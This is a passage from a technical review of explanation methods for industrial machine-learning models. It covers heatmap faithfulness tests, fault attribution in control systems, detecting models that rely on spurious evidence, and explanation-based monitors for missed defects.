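where *A*ₖ is the *k*th feature map and *a*ₖ is the average gradient of the verdict's score with respect to that map. It then stretches the result to the size of the photograph. This can make a heatmap look more detailed than it is, since the last grid may have only a few cells.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

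*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *R* is a unit's relevance and *z*ᵢⱼ is the signal from unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received signals of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. When positive and negative signals nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become huge, so practical versions add a small correction.

RISE needs no access to the network's internals. It covers random parts of a photograph with thousands of different masks, one at a time, records the network's confidence for each, and averages the masks weighted by that confidence. Parts that were visible when confidence was high get high scores. With 4,000 masks and 4 milliseconds per run, one heatmap takes 16 seconds, which is too slow for a conveyor but acceptable for a test in the office.

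A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. For an anomaly detector on a steel-rolling mill, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, searched for the input *x* that minimises

*λ*₁ × (total change from the real input) + *λ*₂ × (anomaly score of *x*) + *λ*₃ × (number of variables changed).

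The weights *λ* set the balance between the three goals. The resulting explanation might be that the detector would have raised no alarm if one motor had drawn 5 percent less current. This is easy to understand, but the lower current may be physically impossible if the motor needed the full amount to turn the rolls.

A model that is interpretable by construction needs none of these calculations. Such models include short decision trees, linear formulas and additive models, which add up one curve per sensor. But reading one can still mislead people about the process. Suppose a linear soft sensor for film thickness adds 5 nanometres per degree on one thermometer and subtracts 4 per degree on another, and both measure the same heater. The two readings rise together, so each extra degree adds 1 nanometre overall, but someone reading the formula might conclude that heat at the second position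 makes the film thinner.

### The deletion test

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should quickly change the network's prediction. The deletion test removes pixels in order, highest-ranked first, and plots the network's confidence in its original prediction against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a lower score is better.

Suppose the camera's network is 95 percent confident that a housing is cracked. Removing pixels in the order one heatmap ranks them, starting with the most important, lowers its confidence to 30 percent after a quarter are gone, then to 10, 5 and 5 percent after half, three quarters and all of them. The area under this confidence curve is about 0.24. With another heatmap, confidence falls only to 90, 70, 40 and 5 percent at the same points, which gives an area of about 0.63. The second heatmap gave high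 ranks to many pixels that the network hardly used.

The test measures faithfulness to the model, so it uses the network's own prediction even if it is wrong. An insertion test does the reverse, adding the highest-ranked pixels to an empty image, and for that test a larger area under the curve is better.

Jakubowski and colleagues tested explanation methods on sensor data by replacing a random 20 of 42 variables with baseline values, 100 times per anomaly. Each time, they compared the change in the anomaly score with the sum of the replaced variables' attributions. A high correlation suggests that the method is faithful to the model. SHAP did best with all eight detectors. LIME did reasonably well with tree-based detectors but poorly with autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce normal data. Counterfactuals, converted into attributions by taking the size of each change, usually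 did worst and took longest to compute.

SHAP has an advantage on this test because it also replaces groups of variables with baseline values and requires the attributions to add up. The data also came from a simulated mill. Still, the study supports using fewer reference cases with SHAP, since reducing them from 100 to 20 made it much faster without making it less faithful.

### An audit on wafer maps

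*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* applied the deletion test to wafer maps, which show where the failed chips lie on a silicon wafer. The researchers trained four networks to sort 172,950 labelled maps into nine classes, such as a scratch or a ring of failures at the edge. Three of the networks keep a spatial grid through their last layer, so the researchers paired them with Grad-CAM. The fourth, a vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, splits the picture into patches and computes attention weights, which control how much information flows between patches. They paired it with attention rollout, which multiplies these weights through all the layers.

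The table gives average deletion scores. The first column covers three training runs per network, and the others one run each.

| Network and its usual method | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred | RISE, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
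| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

For the last two networks, Grad-CAM was no better than removing pixels in random order. In the run that included this comparison, ResNet18 scored 0.486 with Grad-CAM and 0.498 with a random order, and DenseNet121 scored 0.544 with Grad-CAM and 0.508 with a random order. Both networks' heatmaps looked smooth and plausible when laid over a wafer, but without the wafer, the ResNet18 heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every defect class.

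These were also the two most accurate networks, so an accurate model can have a useless heatmap. The explanation method caused the weak scores, since Grad-CAM did just as badly on ViT-Tiny (0.492) and RISE did well on all four networks. The ranking was also the same on the 140 maps that every network classified correctly.

Blurring the pixels instead of setting them to zero largely reversed the order, and the two pairs with the best scores became the two worst. On a wafer map, zero means "no wafer here", so zeroing deletes the failed chips. Blurring replaces each pixel with a mixture of its neighbours, which can leave enough of a compact cluster for the network to recognise it. The researchers therefore prefer zeroing for wafer maps. But a hole in the middle of a wafer is unlike anything in the training data, so zeroing might lower confidence for that reason alone.

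RISE's score of about 0.1 also needs some caution, because RISE finds important pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, and its score is measured by setting pixels to zero too. On a second dataset, colour photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts, RISE scored between 0.66 and 0.94 and did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used it.

The colour photographs came with outlines of the real defects, so the heatmaps could also be compared with those outlines. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped the defects more than any other network's, but had the worst deletion score of the usual methods, 0.770. A heatmap can therefore highlight the crack in a pump housing even when the network's decision depended mostly on something else, and checking only whether the heatmap highlights the defect would not reveal this.

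### Tests with known causes

Plant staff often want an explanation to identify the faulty component. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested whether explanations of anomalies in industrial control systems (ICS) do this, using cases where the manipulated component was known. They used recordings from two research water plants, one for treatment and one for distribution, where operators had deliberately changed sensor readings or actuator commands. They also made similar changes in a simulated chemical plant, for a total of 156 manipulated sensors and actuators across the three plants.

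Their neural-network detectors predict the next value of every sensor and actuator from the previous 50 time steps, and raise an alarm when the total prediction error is too large. The simplest way to find the cause is to rank the components by prediction error. Fung and colleagues compared this with learned attribution methods, using the manipulated component's average rank as a fraction of the list's length. A value of 0.2 means a fifth of the way down the list, and a random order would give about 0.5. The table shows the range over three types of network.

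| Method | Window ends at the alarm | Window begins with the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 0.141–0.187 | 0.146–0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.221–0.257 | 0.150–0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.193–0.224 | 0.139–0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.236–0.246 | 0.083–0.112 |

At the time of the alarm, every learned method in the table did worse than ranking components by their raw errors. Even that ranking put the right component first in only 24 to 39 percent of cases. LEMNA improved most when the window began with the anomaly, with its score falling from 0.246 to 0.112 on one network. In a plant with 50 components, that would move the right component from about 12th place to 6th.

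The timing of the alarm matters because the window is still mostly normal data if the alarm is early, and the disturbance has already spread if it is late. In one case from the treatment plant, the alarm sounded more than 100 seconds after a chemical sensor's reading changed, and by then many other readings had moved away from their predicted values. An attribution that highlights those other readings may be faithful to the detector but still lead the technician to the wrong place.

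At the time of the alarm, nobody knows when the anomaly began. An engineer reviewing stored data afterwards can try several starting points, and Fung and colleagues recommend using attributions this way. LEMNA also worked about as well on anomalies the detector had missed, provided the window began at the right moment.

Averaging several methods helped when the start time was unknown. The researchers put the raw errors, saliency map scores and LEMNA scores on a common scale and added them. For actuators, they gave the saliency map and LEMNA scores 2.5 times the weight of the raw errors, which were less reliable there. The combination had the lowest average rank at most time steps and did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose the weight using the same anomalies they tested it on, so the gain may be smaller at a new plant, but an unweighted average also beat the individual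 methods.

Later results vary greatly between plants. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, tested SHAP, LEMNA and LIME on the two water plants, averaging each method's results over the 50 time steps after the alarm. At the treatment plant, the average ranks were 0.291 for SHAP, 0.302 for LEMNA and 0.359 for LIME, and no method put the right component first more than 7 percent of the time. At the distribution plant, where they tested only anomalies in single components, LEMNA's average rank was 0.117, and both LEMNA and SHAP put the right component first about 70 percent of the time.

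The study's own method also models how pairs of components act together. It did better than SHAP when several components were manipulated at once (0.154 compared with 0.189), but that comparison covers only eight detected attacks. Over all the treatment plant's anomalies, it did worse than SHAP. The study did not include the simplest method, ranking components by raw prediction error, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods is better than that.

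### Correlated sensors

Most explanation methods calculate a sensor's effect on the model's output by replacing its reading with another value. Choosing that value without regard to the other sensors can produce an impossible combination of readings. Suppose two thermometers on the same vessel always agree to within a degree. Changing one reading from 200 °C to 150 °C creates a case unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output may be meaningless.

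Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, therefore choose replacements that fit the other readings. For sensor *j*, the attribution is the average of

*f*(all readings) − *f*(all readings, with sensor *j* replaced),

where *f* is the anomaly score. The usual, or marginal, version draws the replacement from all of the sensor's normal readings. The conditional version draws it from moments when the other sensors had similar values. If one thermometer has drifted to 230 °C and the other still reads 200 °C, the replacement is close to 200. The anomaly score then drops, and the drifted thermometer gets the blame.

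They tested this on the water-treatment data, measuring what share of the manipulated components appeared among the top three. Standard SHAP found 5.5 percent, slightly less than the 5.9 percent that three random picks out of 51 would find. The version that groups each sensor's readings found 39.3 percent, and the conditional method found up to 53.7 percent. Like Avdalović and colleagues, they did not compare it with ranking raw prediction errors. They also tried the method on data from a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, where it consistently identified the sensors whose data they had altered with artificial anomalies. Real faults are probably harder to trace because they spread through the process.

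Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input the model ignores, which is a drawback when the purpose is to check what the model relies on. Suppose two thermometers always agree, and a model outputs the first one's reading and ignores the second. The average reading is 150 °C and today both read 200 °C. Marginal Shapley values attribute all 50 degrees of the difference to the first thermometer. Conditional Shapley values attribute 25 degrees to each, because knowing either reading is enough to predict the output.

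Marginal replacement is therefore better for finding out which inputs a model uses, and conditional replacement for locating a fault. An engineer can also treat two sensors that always move together as one input. This avoids the impossible combinations, but the attribution then can't show which sensor mattered.

### Random variation and disagreement

A sampled Shapley value changes each time the software calculates it. In the film-thickness example, a single random order gives temperature 6 half of the time and 10 otherwise. When temperature gets 6, pressure also gets 6, so the two look equally important, although their true values are 8 and 4. With *N* orders, the standard deviation of temperature's value is 2/√*N*, or 0.2 for 100 orders.

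Cohen, Byon and Huan (2023), in *To Trust or Not*, measured this variation for a network that predicts how many more flights a jet engine can make, using 129 inputs from simulated engines. They repeated each calculation 30 times and recorded the sum of the attributions, which should equal the prediction. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 reduced the standard deviation of the sum from 5.39 flights to 1.79, but the whole experiment took about 30 minutes instead of 3. Halving the variation takes roughly four times as many samples.

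More sampling makes the attribution more precise but does not make the method more faithful. Stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, does not guarantee faithfulness either, since a heatmap that always highlights the same corner is perfectly stable. Stability is still usually desirable, and SHAP was the most stable method for most of the detectors that Jakubowski and colleagues tested. But in the wafer audit, DenseNet121's heatmaps were among the most stable and the least faithful.

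Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. For the fault score that stops rising at 210 °C, a saliency map at 230 °C gives temperature a score of zero, and so does LIME if its altered copies stay within a few degrees. Integrated gradients gives it 10. A counterfactual would show that the temperature has to fall below 210 °C before the fault score changes. All of these results are correct, but an operator who saw only the saliency map would look for the fault elsewhere.

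Agreement between explanation methods is only limited evidence that they are true to the model. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on a network that diagnoses faults in a simulated chemical plant. The two methods picked out the same inputs in most cases, and where they differed, SHAP sometimes seemed closer to the root cause. The researchers judged this from their knowledge of the process, so the results are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but both methods could share a weakness, such as a badly chosen baseline.

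### Accepting or rejecting a method

The following procedure combines the wafer audit's recommendations with the lessons from the sensor tests.

1. Decide what the explanation is for. To check which evidence a model relies on, the method has to be faithful to the model. To find a broken sensor, it also has to point to the cause and not to the side effects.
2. Try an interpretable model first. If it performs nearly as well on new data, use it and skip the deletion test.
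3. Otherwise, choose two or three methods that fit the model. Grad-CAM suits image networks that keep a spatial grid, and attention rollout suits transformers like ViT-Tiny. For sensor data, calculate one score per sensor and choose marginal or conditional replacement according to the purpose.
4. Run the deletion test on at least 200 cases that were not used for training, and compare each method with a random order. In the wafer audit, scores varied so much between maps that an average over 200 had a margin of error of about 0.04. Repeat the test with every type of replacement that makes physical sense, and reject a method that doesn't clearly beat the random order each time.
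5. Compare the explanations of very different inputs. If a scratch and a ring of failures produce the same heatmap, reject the method.
6. Repeat the calculation with new random samples until the top few inputs stay the same. If they keep changing, use more samples or report the tied inputs together.
7. If the purpose is to find faults, test the method on faults with known causes, using only the data available at the time of the alarm. Compare it with ranking the raw prediction errors, and keep the simpler ranking if it does as well.
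8. Record the model, method and type of replacement that passed, and repeat the tests whenever the model is retrained.

After Step 4, an engineer can be left with no acceptable explanation method. This would have happened with the two most accurate wafer networks if Grad-CAM had been the only candidate. The plant can still use such a network with an uncertainty estimate and physical checks, but it should not show the inspector the heatmap.

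## Using explanations before deployment to find models that rely on the wrong evidence

The camera network that learned to recognise blue trays will pass any test that uses the same trays. Researchers call this reliance on the wrong evidence the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended gestures. Explanations can reveal such a fault before the plant relies on the model, but only if the explanation method can show the wrong evidence and somebody recognises that it is wrong.

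### Why accuracy and calibration don't reveal the fault

Suppose the plant tests the network on 1,000 housings, half of them cracked. Workers have put 98 percent of the cracked ones on blue trays and 98 percent of the sound ones on grey trays, and the network has learned only to tell blue from grey.

| | Blue tray (verdict: reject) | Grey tray (verdict: pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked housings | 490, all verdicts right | 10, all verdicts wrong |
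| Sound housings | 10, all verdicts wrong | 490, all verdicts right |

The network makes 20 errors, so a monitor that assigns every verdict a 2 percent chance of error is perfectly calibrated. Adding tray colour to an uncertainty wrapper wouldn't help, because the error rate is 2 percent on both colours. The engineer will find the fault only by checking rare combinations, such as cracked housings on grey trays, where every verdict is wrong. If the plant switches entirely to grey trays, the network will pass every cracked housing, and the monitor will still put the chance of error at 2 percent.

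Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image networks on data with the same 98-to-2 imbalance. They used 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each rare combination had only 8 images for training and 2 for validation. The networks scored well overall on both sets, but on new images their accuracy on the worst combination was below 10 percent in several cases. The networks had often memorised the rare training images, so checking each combination in the training set wouldn't have revealed the fault either. Delzer and Bender explain that networks tend to rely on simple features when several predict the answer, and tray colour is much simpler than a hairline crack.

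### An inspection model that relied on speckle

The wrong evidence can be hard to see. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied anomaly detectors for MVTec, a public collection of product photographs in 15 categories. These detectors train only on photographs of good products. They give each new photograph an anomaly score, and the plant rejects products that score above a threshold.

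Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, compares photographs pixel by pixel. Its score is

softmin over *j* of ‖*x* − *u*ⱼ‖²,

where *x* is the new photograph, *u*ⱼ is a training photograph, and softmin is a smoothed minimum that gives the most weight to the closest matches. For five categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), the detector reached F1 scores above 0.9. The F1 score combines the share of rejected products that really are defective with the share of defective products that the detector finds, and 1 is perfect.

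Heatmaps from relevance propagation put most of the anomaly score on the real defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background. To find out why, the researchers split the score by frequency as well as by pixel. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. The researchers added a step that converts the photograph into frequencies and straight back again. This leaves the score unchanged, but relevance propagation can now give each frequency its share. For the distance to one training photograph, the share of frequency *k* is

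(*v*ₖ · (*x* − *u*))² / ‖*x* − *u*‖²,

where *v*ₖ is the wave pattern of that frequency.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels differ from the training photograph by 3 and 1. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10, so a heatmap attributes 90 percent of it to the first pixel. The same differences can also be split into a shared part, with both pixels brighter by 2, and an alternating part of +1 and −1. These contribute 8 and 2, so the low frequency accounts for 80 percent of the distance and the high frequency for 20 percent.

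In the real photographs, the background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies. Fine speckle has nothing to do with whether a pill is chipped, so the researchers suspected that the detector would fail if the speckle changed. They tested this by changing how software shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original routine kept some pixels and skipped those in between, which preserves speckle. The new routine blended neighbouring pixels, which gives a better picture. The table shows average F1 scores for the five categories.

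| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors with fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

D2Neighbors missed 4 percent of defective products with the original resizing and 26 percent with the new one. Removing the speckle lowered the anomaly scores, so more defective products fell below the threshold.

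The second and third rows show how the distance formula affects this weakness. Suppose a defect changes 50 pixels by 1 unit each, and speckle changes 10,000 background pixels by 0.1 each. With absolute differences, the speckle adds 1,000 to the distance and the defect adds 50. The defect still adds 50 with squares or fourth powers, but the speckle adds only 100 with squares and 1 with fourth powers. In the experiment, however, fourth powers helped only a little.

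PatchCore is a more advanced detector that compares small patches of the picture using features from a pre-trained network. Its F1 score also fell, but by less. Blurring every photograph before it reached the model removed nearly all of the loss for both detectors and also improved their scores under the original resizing. But blurring could erase hairline cracks, so a plant that used this fix would need to retest its detector on the thinnest cracks.

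The experiment simulated deployment, and the five categories were those on which D2Neighbors had done well. Resetting the threshold using photographs from the new routine might also have recovered part of the loss. These figures come from the study's 2024 preprint. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, says the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

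Kauffmann and colleagues blame the design of the detectors more than the data. Nobody had shown the detectors which details to ignore, so more photographs of good products wouldn't necessarily help. An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), found that detectors with different designs made different mistakes. One detector correctly rejected a contaminated bottle but reacted mainly to fine detail around the rim. Another rejected an open zipper because of the edge between its fabric and the white background.

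The 2020 study also scored how well the heatmaps matched the outlines of real defects, and subtracted that score from the detection score. On toothbrushes, one detector scored 96 out of 100 for detection and 20 for the match. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but a heatmap that covers only part of a defect also gets a low match score.

A plant's model can also inherit the problem from a pre-trained model. In the 2024 study, the image model CLIP treated two photographs of rubbish trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test photograph, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Removing the internal features that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0 percent. An inspection model built on CLIP might rely on a printed part number in the same way.

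### Explanations of sensor models

On sensor data, explanations have led to measured improvements, but none of the studies below found a model that relied on the wrong evidence. Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, used explanations to choose how much data a network should read at once. The network uses the electric current of a small computer board to detect whether the board is running normally, has a faulty fan or has an unstable voltage supply. The researchers split the current into five components, such as its local average level, its peaks and its rapid fluctuations, and calculated a Shapley value for each. They could calculate these values exactly because five components form only 32 combinations.

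The network relied most on the level, and many of its errors occurred where normal operation and a faulty fan produced similar levels. The researchers expected longer windows to help because they would more often include several levels. Accuracy rose from 83.8 percent with windows of 100 readings to 87.9 percent with 200 and 92.3 percent with 400.

An engineer who simply tried the same three window lengths would have found the same improvement. Jutte and Odyurt leave a comparison with automated tuning to future work. The original model relied on relevant but insufficient evidence, which is a different fault from the blue-tray network's.

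In *Explainability*, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021) used relevance scores to choose which inputs to remove from a network that diagnoses faults in a chemical process. They averaged each input's score over correctly classified training cases, removed the lowest-scoring inputs, and retrained the network until its validation accuracy was at least as high as before. This can simplify a model and may make it more accurate, but it can't remove a shortcut. If tray colour were one of the inputs, it would have the highest score and stay in the model.

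Gravanis and colleagues compared integrated gradients with SHAP on a standard simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, and obtained only plausible explanations. For a fault in the reactor's cooling water, both methods highlighted the reactor's temperature and the cooling water's temperature and flow. For a fault in the feed's composition, integrated gradients highlighted the reactor's cooling system, while SHAP highlighted the compressor's power and another vessel's cooling water. The researchers preferred SHAP in this case because the variables it highlighted had moved further from normal.

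That comparison is better evidence about the process than about the classifier. The researchers did not test whether changing the highlighted variables changed the diagnosis, and they did not retrain the model. The plant's control system also responds to most faults by adjusting the reactor, so reactor variables would look like reasonable evidence for almost any fault.

### From many explanations to a repair

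To look for wrong evidence, an engineer should collect explanations for several hundred outputs, using a method that has passed the deletion test. They must include explanations of correct outputs, because nearly all of the blue-tray verdicts are correct. A handful of heatmaps is not enough because, as Delzer and Bender point out, some inputs don't contain the misleading feature and their explanations look fine.

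Software can then group similar explanations. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, calculates the similarity of two heatmaps *h*₁ and *h*₂, for example as

exp(−‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖² / 2*σ*²),

where *σ* sets how quickly similarity fades. It links each heatmap to its closest neighbours and looks for clusters among the links. For the camera, one cluster might highlight cracks and another the edge of the tray. Lists of scores for each sensor can be grouped in the same way.

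Next, an engineer who knows the process looks at each cluster and asks whether the highlighted feature could have anything to do with the result. If it couldn't, she can test whether the model relies on it by changing only that feature. For example, she could photograph 100 cracked housings on blue trays and again on grey ones. If 90 verdicts change from "reject" to "pass", the network depends on the tray. Photographing some housings twice on the same tray would show how many verdicts change by chance. For a sensor model, she could rerun stored data after replacing the suspected sensor's readings with other plausible values.

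The simplest fix is to remove the feature by cropping the tray out of the picture, blurring the speckle or dropping the sensor. If that isn't possible, the plant can add the missing combinations to the training data. This is easier in a factory than in a hospital, because a technician can move a cracked housing to a grey tray in a few seconds.

When nobody can set up the missing cases physically, software can generate images of them. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods and found counterfactual knowledge distillation the most consistently effective. In this method, a generator alters each image just enough to change the network's classification, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the generator has only turned a blue tray grey, the expert still sees a cracked housing, and the altered image is added to the training set with the label "cracked". In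 the experiments, a second network trained on balanced data took the expert's role. A plant would need people who can judge generated images almost as reliably as that network.

After the repair, the engineer repeats the tray test on housings not used in the repair and checks that accuracy on ordinary cases hasn't fallen. She also generates new explanations, because the network may now rely on another shortcut, and recalibrates it, because its scores have changed. Rare combinations need enough test cases. With two cracked housings on grey trays, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and Delzer and Bender found that so few cases made choosing between repaired models unreliable. With 59 such housings and no errors, the plant could be 95 percent confident that the error rate for that combination is below 5 percent.

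### When the wrong evidence stays hidden

This procedure depends on a person recognising the wrong evidence. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays and photographs of dogs to train networks to rely on a false clue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background), and confirmed that adding the clue to an image usually changed the network's answer to the one associated with that clue.

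They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who had not been warned about false clues gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible false clues, only one method lowered the median to 2. That method measures how much the model's output depends on a concept the user defined in advance, so it only helps someone who already suspects a particular false clue.

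Heatmaps can also raise a false suspicion that a model relies on the wrong evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, a simple gradient map scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when the network ignored it. An engineer who trusted the map could spend weeks removing a harmless tag, so the suspicion needs testing before anyone starts a repair.

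Heatmaps can miss some evidence because they show where it is in an image, while a property such as blur concerns how that area looks. Researchers struggled to detect reliance on the blurred background with these methods, even when they knew what to look for. The speckle in the product photographs caused the same problem. Ordinary heatmaps pointed mostly at real defects, and only the split by frequency showed what the detector was using in the background.

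Clustering also fails when the wrong evidence is complex or the exceptions are rare. Delzer and Bender found usable clusters for some datasets only after a lot of tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the answer could have found them.

An engineer can partly make up for this by testing the model under each harmless change expected at the plant, such as a new lamp, different trays or an update to the image software, even if she doesn't suspect a problem. Changing the resizing routine would have exposed the weakness of D2Neighbors without any heatmaps. However, the drop in the F1 score alone would not have shown her what to repair, whereas the split by frequency pointed to the blur.

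## Using explanations during operation to flag single outputs

An engineer can study a few hundred heatmaps in a week before deployment, but during operation the camera system inspects 10,000 housings a shift, too many for anyone to check each heatmap. An explanation can therefore work as a monitor only if software reduces it to a number and compares that number with a threshold. The main reason to try this is to catch confident errors on ordinary input, which uncertainty estimates tend to miss. When the network passes a cracked housing with a high score, its heatmaps may still contain a trace of the crack.

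### Comparing two heatmaps of one photograph

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, propose such a monitor for networks that sort photographs into "defect" and "no defect". It checks only "no defect" outputs because it is meant to find missed defects. It uses two types of heatmap. Grad-CAM is class-specific, so its map of the evidence for "defect" differs from its map for "no defect". FullGrad combines gradients from every layer and is class-agnostic in practice, so its maps for the two classes look almost identical. Both FullGrad maps highlight whatever stands out from the background.

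If the network has missed a real defect, the FullGrad map and the "defect" map tend to highlight the same spot. On a sound part they usually differ, because there is no defect for both to highlight. The monitor converts each heatmap into a mask by keeping only its brighter areas. It then measures overlap as the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The score is

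ΔIoU = IoU("defect" mask, FullGrad mask) − IoU("no defect" mask, FullGrad mask),

and the monitor flags the verdict if the score exceeds 0.2.

For the camera, suppose the FullGrad mask for a cracked housing covers 100 cells of a grid. The "reject" mask covers 80 cells and shares 60 of them with the FullGrad mask, so the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. The "pass" mask covers 200 cells and shares 30 with the FullGrad mask, so the overlap is 30/270, or 0.11. The difference is 0.39, and the monitor flags the "pass" verdict.

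The method needs no retraining, but it can work only if the network still associates the crack with "reject" to some degree. If the network learned from wrong labels that hairline cracks are harmless casting marks, the "reject" map is unlikely to highlight them.

### How many reviews each catch takes

Dong and colleagues used two benchmarks. The larger, Kolektor SDD2, has 1,004 test photographs of industrial surfaces, 110 of them with defects. Their basic network gave 906 "no defect" verdicts, of which 19 were wrong. A second network, with added attention modules, gave 895, of which 14 were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also flagged every "no defect" verdict that the basic network gave with a confidence below 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

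| Monitor | Verdicts flagged | Missed defects caught | Expected catch from random flagging | Flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network, confidence below 0.95 | 15 of 906 | 2 of 19 | 0.3 | 13.3% |
| Basic network, heatmap difference | 74 of 906 | 10 of 19 | 1.6 | 13.5% |
| Attention network, heatmap difference | 128 of 895 | 10 of 14 | 2.0 | 7.8% |
| Basic network, enhanced heatmap difference | 485 of 906 | 17 of 19 | 10.2 | 3.5% |
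| Attention network, enhanced heatmap difference | 645 of 895 | 14 of 14 | 10.1 | 2.2% |

On the basic network, the heatmap monitor caught five times as many missed defects as the confidence threshold, but it also flagged five times as many verdicts. It wrongly flagged 64 good parts, compared with 13 for the confidence threshold. With either monitor, an inspector would find one missed defect for every seven or eight parts checked, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage for the heatmap monitor at equal review effort.

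The researchers could have tested whether the explanation check was better by raising the confidence threshold until it also flagged 74 verdicts. To match the explanation check, the confidence check would have had to catch 8 more missed defects among the 59 extra flags. It might have fallen short, because extra flags usually find fewer errors as a threshold gets stricter. But 2 catches in 15 flags are too few to judge how well the confidence score works, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of flags that catch a missed defect runs from about 2 to 40 percent. Confident errors are still a real problem, because 17 of the 19 missed defects had passed the 0.95 threshold.

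To catch the remaining misses, Dong and colleagues slightly alter each photograph to raise the network's "defect" score, then recompute the heatmaps. This enhancement makes faint defects easier to find, but it can also make harmless marks look more like defects. On the attention network, the enhanced monitor caught all 14 misses (reported as 100 percent recall). But it flagged 72 percent of the "no defect" verdicts, and flagging that many at random would catch about 10 of the 14.

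Random flagging would catch all 14 only about 1 percent of the time, so the enhanced score contains some information. But the plain score caught 10 with 128 flags, and adding 517 random flags would catch the other four about one time in five. At the earlier prices of $2 for a review and $200 for a missed defect, the plain monitor would cost $1,056 on this test and the enhanced one $1,290.

These samples are very small. With 10 of 19 misses caught, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 29 to 76 percent. On the other benchmark, Kolektor SDD, the network missed only one defect. The heatmap monitor caught it but also flagged 21 of the 105 good parts, and picking 22 verdicts at random would have included the miss 21 percent of the time. Defects are unusually common in SDD2, at 11 percent of the test photographs, so on most production lines a smaller share of flags would point to real defects.

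Dong and colleagues acknowledge the large number of false flags and say many of the flagged good parts had marks resembling real defects. They describe their score as the first criterion proposed for telling when a model's output may be wrong. That claim is too broad, because Chow analysed rules for rejecting doubtful outputs in 1970, and *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) had already used explanations to predict a driving model's failures. *Fibres of Failure* (2018) groups inputs on which a model makes similar errors. For a model of energy use in metallurgy, subtracting each group's average error significantly improved the predictions.

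Earlier researchers also worked on confident errors. The thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes ConfidNet, a second network that learns to estimate the probability that the first network assigns to the true answer. ConfidNet can also be overconfident: when a classifier misclassified a 3 as a 9 with a confidence of 0.93, ConfidNet lowered the figure only to 0.74. Comparing class-specific and class-agnostic heatmaps to find missed defects may still be new.

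### Comparing an explanation with those of known cases

Another approach is to learn what explanations normally look like when the model is right. Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, applied this to a network that diagnoses 15 abnormal conditions in a simulated nuclear plant, such as a leaking steam generator tube. They used relevance propagation to score how much each of the 391 monitored readings contributed to a diagnosis. A second classifier then learned the usual pattern of scores for each condition. To show it what a wrong diagnosis looks like, they also gave it the scores for the network's second-choice diagnosis, labelled as wrong.

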